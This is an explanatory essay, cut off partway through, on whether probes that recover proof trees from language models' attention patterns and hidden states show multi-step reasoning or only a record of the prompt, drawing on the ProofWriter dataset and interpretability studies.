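# Recovering a Proof Tree from a Language Model: Evidence of Reasoning or a Copy of the Prompt?

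## Facts, rules, proofs, and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Current models can answer questions that take several steps of logic, but the answers alone don't show how the models reach them. Some researchers have therefore studied the models' internals with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property of a problem from the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. In a few studies, probes recovered a good part of the proof of the correct answer. If a probe can recover a proof tree from a model's internals, has the model carried out the proof?

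The question is hard because the prompts in these studies usually state the facts and rules that the proof needs, so much of the proof's structure is already in the prompt before the model computes anything. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models follow a reasoning process or recall answers memorized from training text. A third possibility is that a model's internals just hold a copy of the prompt.

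### A small example

Take a prompt with two facts and two rules:

- Anne is kind.
- Anne is young.
- If someone is kind and young then they are quiet.
- If someone is quiet then they are rich.

The question is whether Anne is rich. Forward chaining is a standard way to work this out. It keeps a list of known statements, which at the start holds only the stated facts. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds that rule's conclusion, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. On the example it runs as follows:

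1. The list holds "Anne is kind" and "Anne is young". The second rule needs "Anne is quiet", which is not there yet. The first rule has both of its conditions, so "Anne is quiet" goes on the list.
2. The second rule now has its condition, so "Anne is rich" goes on the list.
3. Neither rule adds anything further and the procedure stops. "Anne is rich" is on the list, so the answer is true.

Backward chaining starts instead from the conclusion, "Anne is rich". It finds the rule that would conclude this, checks whether Anne is quiet, and continues until it reaches the stated facts. Both procedures find the same proof here, so we cannot tell from the proof alone which one was used.

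If "Anne is young" is changed to "Anne is not young" and the rules stay the same, the first rule lacks one of its conditions. The second rule still lacks the fact it needs, "Anne is quiet", so forward chaining stops without adding anything.

This pair of prompts separates three things that a probe might recover. The first is the *premise graph*, the network of stated facts and rules, with a link from each condition of a rule to its conclusion. In the example it has three links: kind → quiet, young → quiet and quiet → rich. Anyone can draw it by matching words, without deciding what is true, and changing Anne's age does not alter any of the links.

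The *proof tree* is the part of the premise graph that derives the answer, with each step at its height. The two facts are at height 0, "Anne is quiet" is at height 1, and "Anne is rich" is at height 2. In a prompt this small, the tree happens to cover the whole graph. If the prompt also said that Anne is big and that big people are rough, the premise graph would gain a link but the proof tree would stay the same.

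A *derived conclusion* is a statement that follows from the premises but does not appear in the prompt. "Anne is quiet" is a derived conclusion of the first prompt. The rules in both prompts contain the word "quiet", but the statement "Anne is quiet" appears in neither prompt and follows only from the first.

| | With "Anne is young" | With "Anne is not young" |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the premise graph | kind → quiet, young → quiet, quiet → rich | the same three |
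| Proof tree for "Anne is rich" | all three links, over heights 0 to 2 | none |
| "Anne is quiet" | true | does not follow |
| "Anne is rich" | true | does not follow |

The first prompt alone can't show whether a probe that outputs the three links is tracking the premise graph or the proof tree. In the second prompt, there is nothing to prove, but tracing matching words back from "rich" gives the same three links. A pair of prompts like this, with the same premise graph but a change in what follows from it, is a *same-graph counterfactual*.

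### The ProofWriter dataset

Training a probe on proofs requires many problems with known proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) published a dataset of the same name that supplies them. Each item has a set of facts and rules, a statement to judge, the answer, and every possible proof of that answer, if any exist. Hou and colleagues used this dataset, and so did Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links with no loops.

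The dataset extends RuleTaker, which Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their program draws names and attributes from small pools and combines them at random into 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. It then runs forward chaining until nothing new follows, picks questions from what it did and did not derive, and uses templates to write everything in English. The pools include "Anne", "kind", "young" and "quiet", but not "rich". Half of the problems also involve relations between animals, such as "The cat chases the dog". Because the rules are random and change from problem to problem, knowledge of real people or animals helps little.

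ProofWriter sorts questions by depth, the number of successive rule applications the proof needs. "Anne is kind" would have depth 0, since it only has to be looked up, while "Anne is quiet" would have depth 1 and "Anne is rich" depth 2. The dataset has five collections of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Real items are much more cluttered than the example. Zhong and colleagues reprint one with 14 facts about four people and nine rules, where the question is whether Fiona is nice. The annotated proof uses one fact, "Fiona is cold", and five rules: cold people are green, green people are young, green and young people are smart, smart people are red, and green and red people are nice. "Fiona is green" is used in three later steps, so the proof is a graph with a reused node and not strictly a tree. That statement is one step from the answer by the shortest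 path and four by the longest. Zhong and colleagues use the longest path so that a statement's position reflects the longest chain that includes it.

In ProofWriter's own annotation, statements and rules alternate. In the example, the two facts lead to the first rule, which leads to "Anne is quiet". That statement leads to the second rule, which leads to "Anne is rich". The annotation therefore includes conclusions that are not in the prompt. A question may have many valid proofs, in some cases more than 3,000. Hou and colleagues dropped questions with more than one proof so that each remaining problem had a single correct tree.

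There are two ways to treat a statement that can't be proved from the prompt. The closed-world version counts it as false. This version allows no negated facts, because leaving a fact out already has the same effect. The results can be counterintuitive. Clark and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Nothing in the prompt proves that the car has gas, so the closed-world answer is that it has none and is not working.

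Only the open-world version allows negated facts, such as "Anne is not young", and it adds a third answer, Unknown. With that fact, the answer to "Anne is rich" becomes Unknown because the rule doesn't show that Anne is quiet, and nothing shows that she isn't. In the closed-world version, the equivalent change is to delete "Anne is young", which makes the answer False. When no proof exists, the annotation is "None". Zhong and colleagues build their graphs from the annotated proofs, so a prompt without a proof provides no graph to train on.

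High scores on such data do not show how a model gets its answers. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on these problems, and it answered 99% of new ones correctly. They then removed sentences that a proof needed, one at a time. Each removal should have changed the answer from true to false, but the model's answer changed in 81% of more than 20,000 trials. They left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'".

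### Tokens, layers and attention

The models in these studies are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; the LLaMA model that Hou and colleagues probed has 32. A token's vector at a given layer is its *hidden state*.

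Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add to the existing vector and do not replace it. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum, which in words and with some rescaling left out is:

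new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state at any layer is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. So information can stay in a hidden state long after it is useful to the model.

To compute attention for a token, the model compares a "query" vector, computed from that token's hidden state, with a "key" vector for each token it can attend to. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, then adds up the tokens' "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The *attention pattern* is the resulting table of weights, which shows how much each token draws on each earlier token at a given layer.

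In the models used in the main probing studies, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A token in "Anne is kind" at the start of the prompt takes in nothing from the rules that come after it, while the last token of the question can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts its next word, here "True" or "False", from the last token's final hidden state, so the end of the prompt is a natural place to look for a finished proof. Hou and colleagues point out that a 100-token prompt produces millions of attention weights in LLaMA, so they kept only the attention from the end of the prompt, averaged it over the heads, and pooled it over the tokens of each statement.

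### Training and scoring a probe

Training a probe does not change the language model. Researchers run many problems through the model and store its hidden states or attention patterns. They label each stored case with the property of interest, such as a statement's height in the annotated proof. They then fit the probe, a classifier, to some of the labeled cases and test it on the rest.

The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Hou and colleagues instead used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the stored cases most similar to it. Probes are deliberately simple because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a more powerful probe may compute the property itself from other information in the hidden states. If the hidden states recorded only Anne's two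 attributes and the two rules, a strong enough probe could in principle work out that Anne is quiet, even if the model had not.

The prompt doesn't contain derived conclusions such as "Anne is quiet", so the model has no hidden states for them. Zhong and colleagues therefore appended each statement of the proof, one at a time, to the full set of facts and rules and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. Their probes use these averages to predict a statement's depth in the graph, the distance between two statements, and whether they are directly linked.

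Accuracy, the share of cases that the probe gets right, can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Fiona's problem has 23 sentences, and the proof uses six of them. A probe that always answered "not in the proof" would be right for the other 17, an accuracy of 74%, without detecting anything.

F1 is less forgiving. It combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

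F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe on Anne's first prompt outputs the three correct links and also kind → rich, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1, and its F1 is about 0.86. Hou and colleagues report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. The probe that always outputs "not in the proof" gets an F1 of 0.85 on that label and 0 on the other, so its macro F1 is 0.425.

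Any score also needs a stated baseline, and a property counts as *decodable* if a probe predicts it better than that baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels, and they subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Hou and colleagues compared against a copy of the model with random weights and rescaled the result so that 0 means no better than that copy and 1 means perfect. An F1 of 0.8 against a baseline of 0.5 becomes 0.6 on this scale. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because beating random labels doesn't show that a probe would beat a direct reading of the prompt's wording.

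According to Barez and colleagues, a good probe score shows that information about the property is present in the model's internals, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires a *causal test*, an experiment that changes part of the internal state and measures the effect on the output. A poor score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too limited to extract it.

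A probe might recover a proof tree for either of two reasons. The model may have worked through the proof, in which case the tree traces the steps it took. Or the probe may have found an *input record*, meaning information in the hidden states that repeats the prompt, without the model having derived anything from it.

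## The case that a recovered proof tree shows the model reasoning

The view that a recovered tree traces a model's own steps goes back to Hou and colleagues, who presented a probe called MechanisticProbe at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in December 2023. They hypothesized that a model answering a multi-step question implicitly holds a tree resembling the correct reasoning process. If so, a simple classifier should be able to reproduce that tree from the model's attention patterns alone. A model that recalls a memorized answer has no obvious need to attend to the statements in a proof, let alone to attend to them in the proof's order.

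Attention is a sensible place to look because if a model uses "Anne is kind" to answer a question at the end of the prompt, attention has to carry that fact there, either directly or through other tokens.

Zhong and colleagues have since made a similar case by probing hidden states, using newer models and longer proofs. Their method, Reasoning DAG Probing, also covers derived conclusions, which MechanisticProbe leaves out.

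### Three tasks with known trees

Hou and colleagues used three tasks. In the simplest, the model receives a shuffled list of 16 numbers and must output the k-th smallest. Suppose k is 3 and the smallest numbers in the list are 8, 12 and 31. One way to solve this is to pick out those three and then take the largest. The tree represents both steps by including these three numbers and placing the answer, 31, one level above the other two.

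For this task, Hou and colleagues finetuned GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by training it further on 980,000 random lists. They trained a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. Each copy had only one question to answer, so the prompt could leave the question out. The prompt contains 16 numbers in random order, without marking which are useful or giving the value of k.

For ProofWriter they used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. Their ProofWriter trees contain only statements that appear in the prompt, so a rule takes the place of its conclusion. If the question is whether Anne is quiet, "Anne is kind" and "Anne is young" are at height 0, and the rule that kind and young people are quiet is at height 1.

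Hou and colleagues kept only problems whose trees have a depth of 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, because deeper trees are ambiguous. In one of their examples, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model could first derive that Erin is rough and then that Erin is white. It could also merge the two rules into "cold people are white" and apply the result to Erin. Both routes are valid, but they use the statements in a different order, and Hou and colleagues had no way to know which route LLaMA would take.

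The third task was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams. The original dataset has no trees, so the researchers used about 1,000 questions that others had annotated with trees.

### Reducing the attention patterns

To keep the probe from learning the task itself, Hou and colleagues gave it only the attention from the last token, averaged over the heads. For LLaMA they cut the weights down further in two ways:

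1. They treated each statement as a single unit. For each token of the question, they averaged its attention over the tokens of a statement, and then took the largest of these averages over the whole question. They chose an average within statements because a maximum can't tell apart statements that share many words.
2. They discarded the layers whose attention LLaMA could do without. Working mostly from the top of the stack, they removed the attention in a layer if accuracy barely fell. With four solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA could lose the attention in 13 of its 32 layers on ProofWriter, at a cost of about 2% in accuracy.

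This leaves one number per statement for each of the 19 remaining layers, showing how strongly the question draws on that statement there.

To check that the last token was enough, they also examined GPT-2's attention from every token. The results were similar. In the lower layers most tokens attended to the k smallest numbers, and in the upper layers most attended to the answer.

### Usefulness and height

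The probe recovers the tree in two stages. It first classifies each statement as useful or not, meaning in the tree or outside it. It then takes the statements that really are in the tree and predicts the height of each one. Hou and colleagues write this as a product of probabilities, where A is the reduced attention, V is the set of useful statements and G is the tree:

P(G | A) = P(V | A) × P(G | V, A)

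The height classifier therefore only has to classify relevant statements. Heights are enough to rebuild the tree because, in all three tasks, each height above 0 has only one node. In a ProofWriter problem of depth 1, predicting heights only requires separating the facts from the rule.

Both classifiers use nearest neighbors, and Hou and colleagues rescale both F1 scores against the copy of the model with random weights:

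score = (F1 with the model − F1 with the random copy) / (1 − F1 with the random copy)

On ProofWriter problems with 24 statements, the F1 for height was 0.905 with LLaMA and 0.518 with the random copy, so the score is 0.387/0.482, or about 0.80. For usefulness, the F1 was 0.533 with LLaMA and 0.484 with the random copy, so the score is only about 0.09. Hou and colleagues multiply all scores by 100, and the scores below are scaled the same way.

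### GPT-2 before and after finetuning

GPT-2 could not do the number task at all before finetuning. Its accuracy was 0% for every k, and the probe found little of the tree in its attention. Finetuning changed both results, as these four values of k show:

| k | Accuracy after finetuning | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | Height before | Height after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.42% | 5.88 | 93.71 | 20.65 | 98.05 |
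| 4 | 94.89% | 20.73 | 88.34 | 8.04 | 92.52 |
| 6 | 92.62% | 24.82 | 86.89 | 11.18 | 95.06 |
| 8 | 91.29% | 22.30 | 78.73 | 1.06 | 93.93 |

The prompts, architecture and probing method were the same before and after finetuning, but the tree became easy to recover when GPT-2 learned the task. Hou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the finetuned model solves the problem by following the tree.

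This is perhaps the best single result for the view that the model reasons. A classifier can't pick out the three smallest numbers in a shuffled list from their positions alone, and k does not appear in the prompt. If the attention patterns separate those numbers from the other 13, the model must have compared sizes somewhere.

The results were similar on a harder version of the task, in which Hou and colleagues lengthened the list to 64 numbers and let k run up to 32. Accuracy fell gradually from nearly 100% to about 15% as k rose. The usefulness score stayed above 30 throughout, while the height score dropped to 0 at a k of around 20. They take this as a sign that GPT-2 does the task in two steps, first picking out the k smallest numbers and then finding the right one among them. When k is large, the model can still roughly do the first step but can no longer do the second.

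### LLaMA on ProofWriter and ARC

LLaMA's answers to ProofWriter questions were no better than chance when the prompt contained only the problem. Hou and colleagues therefore tested it in two other settings. In the first, called "4-shot", four solved examples came before the problem. In the second, they finetuned LLaMA's attention parameters on the task, which raised its accuracy to 100%. They probed the model on 1,024 randomly chosen test problems.

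The results for problems of depth 1 depend heavily on how many statements the prompt contains:

| Statements in the prompt | Usefulness, 4-shot | Height, 4-shot | Usefulness, finetuned | Height, finetuned | 4-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 100 | – | 100 | 94.81% |
| 4 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 | 95.12% |
| 8 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 | 92.19% |
| 12 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 | 90.53% |
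| 16 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 | 89.55% |
| 20 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 | 88.38% |
| 24 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 | 86.13% |

When there are only two statements, both belong to the tree, so there is no usefulness score. The height score of 100 in that row means little, because the probe also got every height right with the random copy.

In the rest of the table, the usefulness score for 4-shot LLaMA falls from 44.83 to 9.39 as irrelevant statements are added. The height score drops at first and then stays near 80. So in long prompts the probe is poor at identifying the useful statements, but it can usually order them once they are identified. Hou and colleagues accept that LLaMA's attention contains only "some information" about which ProofWriter statements are useful. Their claim about reasoning steps rests mainly on the height scores.

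Finetuned LLaMA scores higher than 4-shot LLaMA in every row from four statements upward, and its height score never drops below 89. Hou and colleagues conclude that finetuning makes the model follow the tree more clearly. They also note that irrelevant statements lower 4-shot LLaMA's scores more, and they interpret this as less robust reasoning. Problems of depth 0, where the model only has to look up the answer, are an exception, with a usefulness score of 57.21 for 4-shot LLaMA and 49.08 after finetuning.

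The results on ARC were nearly the opposite. The usefulness scores were 97.49 for trees of depth 1 and 96.49 for trees of depth 2, while the height scores were 61.73 and 53.40. LLaMA answered only about 56% of these questions correctly. Still, all the scores on both datasets were well above 0, and Hou and colleagues take this to establish that the attention patterns contain information about the tree.

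### The order in which the tree appears

A model that works through a proof should compute the early steps before the later ones. Hou and colleagues tested this by giving the probe attention from only the first layer, then the first two, and so on.

In finetuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the usefulness score was high in the first few layers, but the height score became high only at layer 10. The average attention weights fit this pattern, since the lower layers focused on the k smallest numbers and the upper layers focused on the answer.

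LLaMA showed a similar sequence on ProofWriter. The usefulness score leveled off at layer 2, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. When Hou and colleagues scored each height separately, they could identify height-0 statements by layer 2 but height-1 statements only in the middle layers. This held for prompts with 4 to 20 statements, and the two scores followed the same pattern on ARC.

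The paper describes LLaMA as first finding the relevant statements and then building the next level of the tree from them. This is a stronger claim than saying the tree is present somewhere in the model. The parts of the proof become decodable in the order someone would use them, whereas a description of the proof could in principle appear all at once.

### Scores and correct answers

If LLaMA gets its answers by following the tree, it should answer better where the tree is easier to recover. To test this, Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and computed 4-shot LLaMA's accuracy and both probing scores on each sample.

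Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score. The two probing scores had almost no correlation with each other. So accuracy tended to be higher on samples where the probe could put the useful statements in order, and the probe's ability to find those statements mattered much less.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a high height score goes with resistance to noise. In each problem, they negated one irrelevant statement by rewriting it as "That [statement] is false", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. After this change, LLaMA's accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where the score was high. They conclude that predictions are more reliable when the model encodes the correct tree.

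A model may hold information without using it. To address this, the researchers also removed certain attention heads from GPT-2, which lowered its accuracy.

### Reasoning DAG Probing

MechanisticProbe covers ProofWriter problems with at most one rule application, and its trees consist of statements from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues studied proofs up to five steps deep, in which every derived conclusion has its own place in the proof. Their main models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, belong to Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

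Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may be incomplete, or the model may produce it after the fact, so it isn't a reliable guide to the model's computation. It also puts every step in a single sequence, although a proof can branch and one conclusion can support several others. Partly for these reasons, Zhong and colleagues asked whether the hidden states reflect the proof's graph structure.

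They describe the graph with three properties. In their example, Fiona is cold, and it follows in turn that she is green, young, smart, red and nice.

*Depth* is a statement's position on the way to the final answer. For each statement, they find the longest path to the answer and subtract its length from the longest such path in the whole graph:

depth(statement) = longest path from any statement to the answer − longest path from this statement to the answer

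"Fiona is cold" is five steps from "Fiona is nice", so its depth is 5 − 5 = 0. "Fiona is green" has a depth of 5 − 4 = 1, and the answer has a depth of 5.

The *distance* between two statements is the length of the longest path from one to the other. If neither leads to the other, as with "Anne is kind" and "Anne is young" in the example with two rules, the pair has no distance, and the distance probe skips it.

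*Adjacency* is 1 if two statements have a direct link and 0 otherwise. Adjacent statements can still have a large distance between them. For example, "Fiona is green" links directly to "Fiona is nice" through the rule that green and red people are nice, so their adjacency is 1, but their distance is 4 because a longer chain also connects them.

### One direction in the hidden states

Zhong and colleagues appended only one statement at a time to the facts and rules, so the input contains none of the other derived steps of the proof. In their view, a successful probe therefore can't be copying a solution the model has been shown.

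The averaged hidden states give one vector z per statement at each layer. All three probes have rank 1, the lowest rank possible. Each has a single list of weights, w, and multiplies it with a vector to produce a single number:

- predicted depth of u = w · z(u)
- predicted distance between u and v = w · |z(u) − z(v)|
- probability that u and v are adjacent = sigmoid(w · |z(u) − z(v)|)

Each probe learns its own w. The vertical bars mean the probe uses the size of each difference, ignoring its sign. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

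The depth probe doesn't learn exact depths. It learns from pairs of statements in the same graph in which u is one step deeper than v, and training minimizes this quantity:

log(1 + e^−(predicted depth of u − predicted depth of v))

The result is about 0.13 if the probe places u two units above v, and about 2.13 if it places u two units below v. Training therefore pushes deeper statements toward higher values. A probe this simple succeeds only if the statements line up in roughly the order of the proof along one direction in the space of hidden states.

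Zhong and colleagues score depth and distance with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. They score adjacency with F1.

They then combine the three predictions into a graph. The statement with the highest predicted depth becomes the final answer. They link every other statement to one deeper statement, the one with the highest adjacency probability. They then add links between pairs whose predicted distance is low enough and whose adjacency probability is high enough, using cutoffs chosen on separate problems. These extra links allow for conclusions that the proof uses more than once. Links always run from lower to higher predicted depth, so the graph can't contain a loop. The final score, DAG-F1, is the F1 of the predicted links against the links in the annotated proof.

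### Where the graph is clearest

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three probes improved quickly over the early layers, peaked around layer 25 and declined slightly toward the end. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the last layers may serve purposes less related to the structure of the reasoning. At their best layers, the probes did far better than three baselines, including one in which the model was given the statement without the facts and rules.

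One test problem, whose proof has six statements and six links, shows how the reconstruction changes across layers. At layer 0, the predicted order of the statements was unstable and many links pointed the wrong way. At layer 7, the reconstruction contained up to four correct links but also many false ones, because the probe gave most statements similar depths. By layer 15, the final answer was in the right place. At layer 22, the order was nearly perfect, and the reconstruction contained four of the six correct links and few false ones. From layer 30 onward, the overall shape stayed the same, but some links became less accurate.

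Predictions were most accurate in earlier layers for shallow statements and in later layers for deep ones. The adjacency probe likewise detected links between neighboring depths fairly early, but links spanning several depths only in later layers. This extends to longer proofs the pattern seen in LLaMA, where the early parts of the tree also became decodable before the later parts.

Larger Qwen3 models gave better probe results. Zhong and colleagues also compared four differently trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. Training aimed at reasoning improved the results only modestly, and less than increasing the model's size did.

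They found the same rise and peak in other model families, including Llama-3.2-3B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, and K2-Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also used linear probes for depth and pairwise distance, on synthetic tasks that involve moving through a tree.

### Correct and incorrect generations

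Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with the models' answers in two ways. In the earlier version of their work, they gave a model the facts, the rules and the question, and let it write up to 1,024 tokens. It answered 804 problems correctly and 230 incorrectly, and ran out of tokens on 862. They applied their depth probes to the same problems.

The probes did better on problems the model answered correctly. The gap was clearest for the overall order of the statements and for identifying the final conclusion. The probes identified the final conclusion especially poorly on problems where the model ran out of tokens. But results for the three groups overlapped considerably, and Zhong and colleagues noted that a clearly recoverable graph does not guarantee a correct answer.

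The later version tracks the graph while the model is writing. Zhong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B at several points in its output, added each statement of the proof in turn and applied the probes. DAG-F1 started at a similar level whether the final answer was correct or incorrect. As the text grew longer, it rose steadily in the correct generations and stayed fairly flat in the incorrect ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a low or flat score could help identify reasoning that will go wrong, even when the model writes out its steps.

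A second method reads the hidden states at the places where the model itself mentions a statement of the proof, without adding any text. Zhong and colleagues used both methods on the four versions of Qwen3-4B. The base version answered early, with little written reasoning, and its DAG-F1 barely changed. In the "thinking" version, which writes at length before it answers, DAG-F1 was rising well before accuracy began to.

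The timing matters because if the graph became recoverable only after the model had written its answer, the probe might just be picking up the finished solution. A rise in recoverability before the answer fits better with the model assembling the proof as it goes, though by then the model has also written many intermediate steps.

### From the January version to "LLMs Think with DAGs"

The first version of *From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, January 24, 2026) introduced probes for depth and distance. According to its abstract, the graph is easiest to recover in intermediate layers, and the results vary with the depth of the statement and the size of the model.

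The later version has a fourth author, Ziyang Li, and a new title, *LLMs Think with DAGs*. Zhong and colleagues added the adjacency probe and used it in the reconstruction, which had earlier relied on distances and gaps in depth. They also added tracking of the graph during generation.

Zhong and colleagues also added two tasks without annotated proofs. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One problem says that Ernesto is 11 and that in three years Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age, then asks how old Jayden is now. Zhong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to turn each worked solution into a graph of plain statements. In this example, "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old" leads to "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old", which leads to the answer, 4. They kept only graphs with a depth of at least 5. The probes again scored highest in intermediate layers, and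 their scores were generally higher than on ProofWriter. Zhong and colleagues think this may be because the statements are more realistic and easier to tell apart.

TACO is a set of programming problems. A converter built each problem's graph from a reference solution in Python, with links showing which lines of the program depend on which others. The final set had only 170 problems for training and 60 for testing. On both tasks, DAG-F1 during generation still broadly followed later accuracy, but with more noise than on ProofWriter.

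The most important addition to the later version is an experiment in which changing the model's hidden states during generation to better fit the correct graph corrected some wrong answers. The earlier version listed the lack of such evidence as a limitation and stated that recoverability alone doesn't imply that the model uses the structure.

### The argument and how strongly each study words it

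The case for reasoning rests on several findings that fit together, not just on high probe scores. GPT-2's attention revealed the tree only after the model had learned the task. In LLaMA and Qwen3, earlier parts of the proof were decodable in earlier layers than the parts that depend on them. LLaMA was more accurate, and less sensitive to irrelevant changes, on problems where the probe recovered the order of the statements well. In Qwen3-14B, the graph became clearer during generations that ended correctly but not during those that failed. All of this is what one would expect if these models work through proofs internally. If they were recalling memorized answers instead, each finding would need a separate explanation, and ProofWriter's random rules would be particularly hard to account for.

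Hou and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that the results suggest that in many cases "the LM indeed is going through a process of multi-step reasoning". Later in the paper, they write that their results show that "LMs indeed reason mechanistically". In the conclusion, they write only that the results lend support to the claim that models "may indeed be reasoning" in this way.

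The two versions from Zhong and colleagues are closer to each other in wording. In January, they took their results to suggest that reasoning in language models is "not only sequential but exhibits measurable internal graph structure". In the later abstract, this wording became "not purely sequential, but reflects measurable latent graph structure". Neither sentence mentions a model carrying out a proof, and the earlier version includes an explicit statement that a recoverable graph does not imply that the model represents symbolic graphs. The later version's title, *LLMs Think with DAGs*, has no such qualification.

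## The case that the probe is reading back the prompt

Under the rival explanation, the probing scores are correct, but the structure was already in the prompt, and the hidden states still contain it because a model needs the prompt's content to predict the next word. A probe that recovers a tree would then be reading a record of the input. The most specific version, the syntactic record hypothesis, is that the hidden states encode how the premises connect but not what follows from them.

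### The information argument

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the general version of the argument. The paper is about how much the language model BERT encodes about grammar, but its reasoning applies to any property of a text, including a proof tree.

It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a label T, written H(T), is the uncertainty about T, measured in bits. The mutual information between T and the prompt X is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

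I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

Suppose the rules are the same as before, and the prompt is equally likely to state that Anne is young or that she is not. Let T be whether "Anne is rich" follows. Without the prompt, there is one bit of uncertainty about T. The prompt X determines T, so H(T | X) is 0 and the mutual information between X and T is one bit.

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt by a fixed procedure, f. The data-processing inequality then applies:

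I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Processing the prompt can lose information about T but can't add any, so the hidden states hold at most the one bit about Anne that the prompt already held. The same limit applies to attention patterns, and to any other label, including the complete proof tree.

In principle, the hidden states need not lose any information either. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a mild assumption because hidden states are long lists of finely graded numbers. One could then recover the sentence from its hidden states, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored hidden states as a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input".

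### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion of a proof is also a function of the prompt. One model could copy the prompt into its last hidden state and do nothing else. Another could also run forward chaining and store "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is rich" next to the copy. Both would hold exactly one bit about whether Anne is rich, and a probe with unlimited computing power would score perfectly on both. So the information argument shows that decodability alone can't establish whether a model has derived anything, but it gives no reason to think that the model hasn't.

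The two models differ in the form the information takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a way to measure this. They fix a set V of predictors, such as all linear ones, and ask how much X helps the best predictor in that set:

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

H_V(T | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when predicting T from X, and H_V(T) is the lowest achieved without X. Their example is an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text for someone with unlimited computing power but almost none for a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message makes the information usable to that reader.

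Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information, so the inequality still holds.

The best justification for simple probes is that they can do little of the computation themselves. Whether Anne is quiet depends on the facts and rules in combination, and ProofWriter's rules change from prompt to prompt, so a weighted sum over the words of the prompt can't determine this in general. If a weighted sum over a hidden state can, the model has probably done much of the computation. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommended the most accurate probe available, because they wanted to estimate the total information in the hidden state. But they accepted that ease of extraction is a separate question and urged researchers to define it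 more rigorously.

Even when information in the hidden state is usable, the model may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) extends the chain from the hidden state to the model's output, which can contain less information about the right answer than the hidden state does. The paper measures what share of that information reaches the output.

Even a simple probe can be reading back the prompt if its labels follow from something simple in the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), citing Kunz and Kuhlmann, says that high probe scores often come from superficial cues in the context. Pimentel and colleagues showed how much such cues can supply by comparing BERT with word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. For predicting parts of speech, BERT was more informative in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, its advantage was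 at most about 12%. Whether a recovered proof tree is evidence of reasoning therefore depends on how much of the tree can be predicted from simple cues in each experiment's text.

### A whole maze in one hidden state

Experiments on mazes show how complete an input record can be. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each input lists, in random order, the pairs of neighboring cells with an open passage between them, then gives a start and a target. The model has to write the path from one to the other. The list of passages corresponds to a premise graph, and the path corresponds to the proof.

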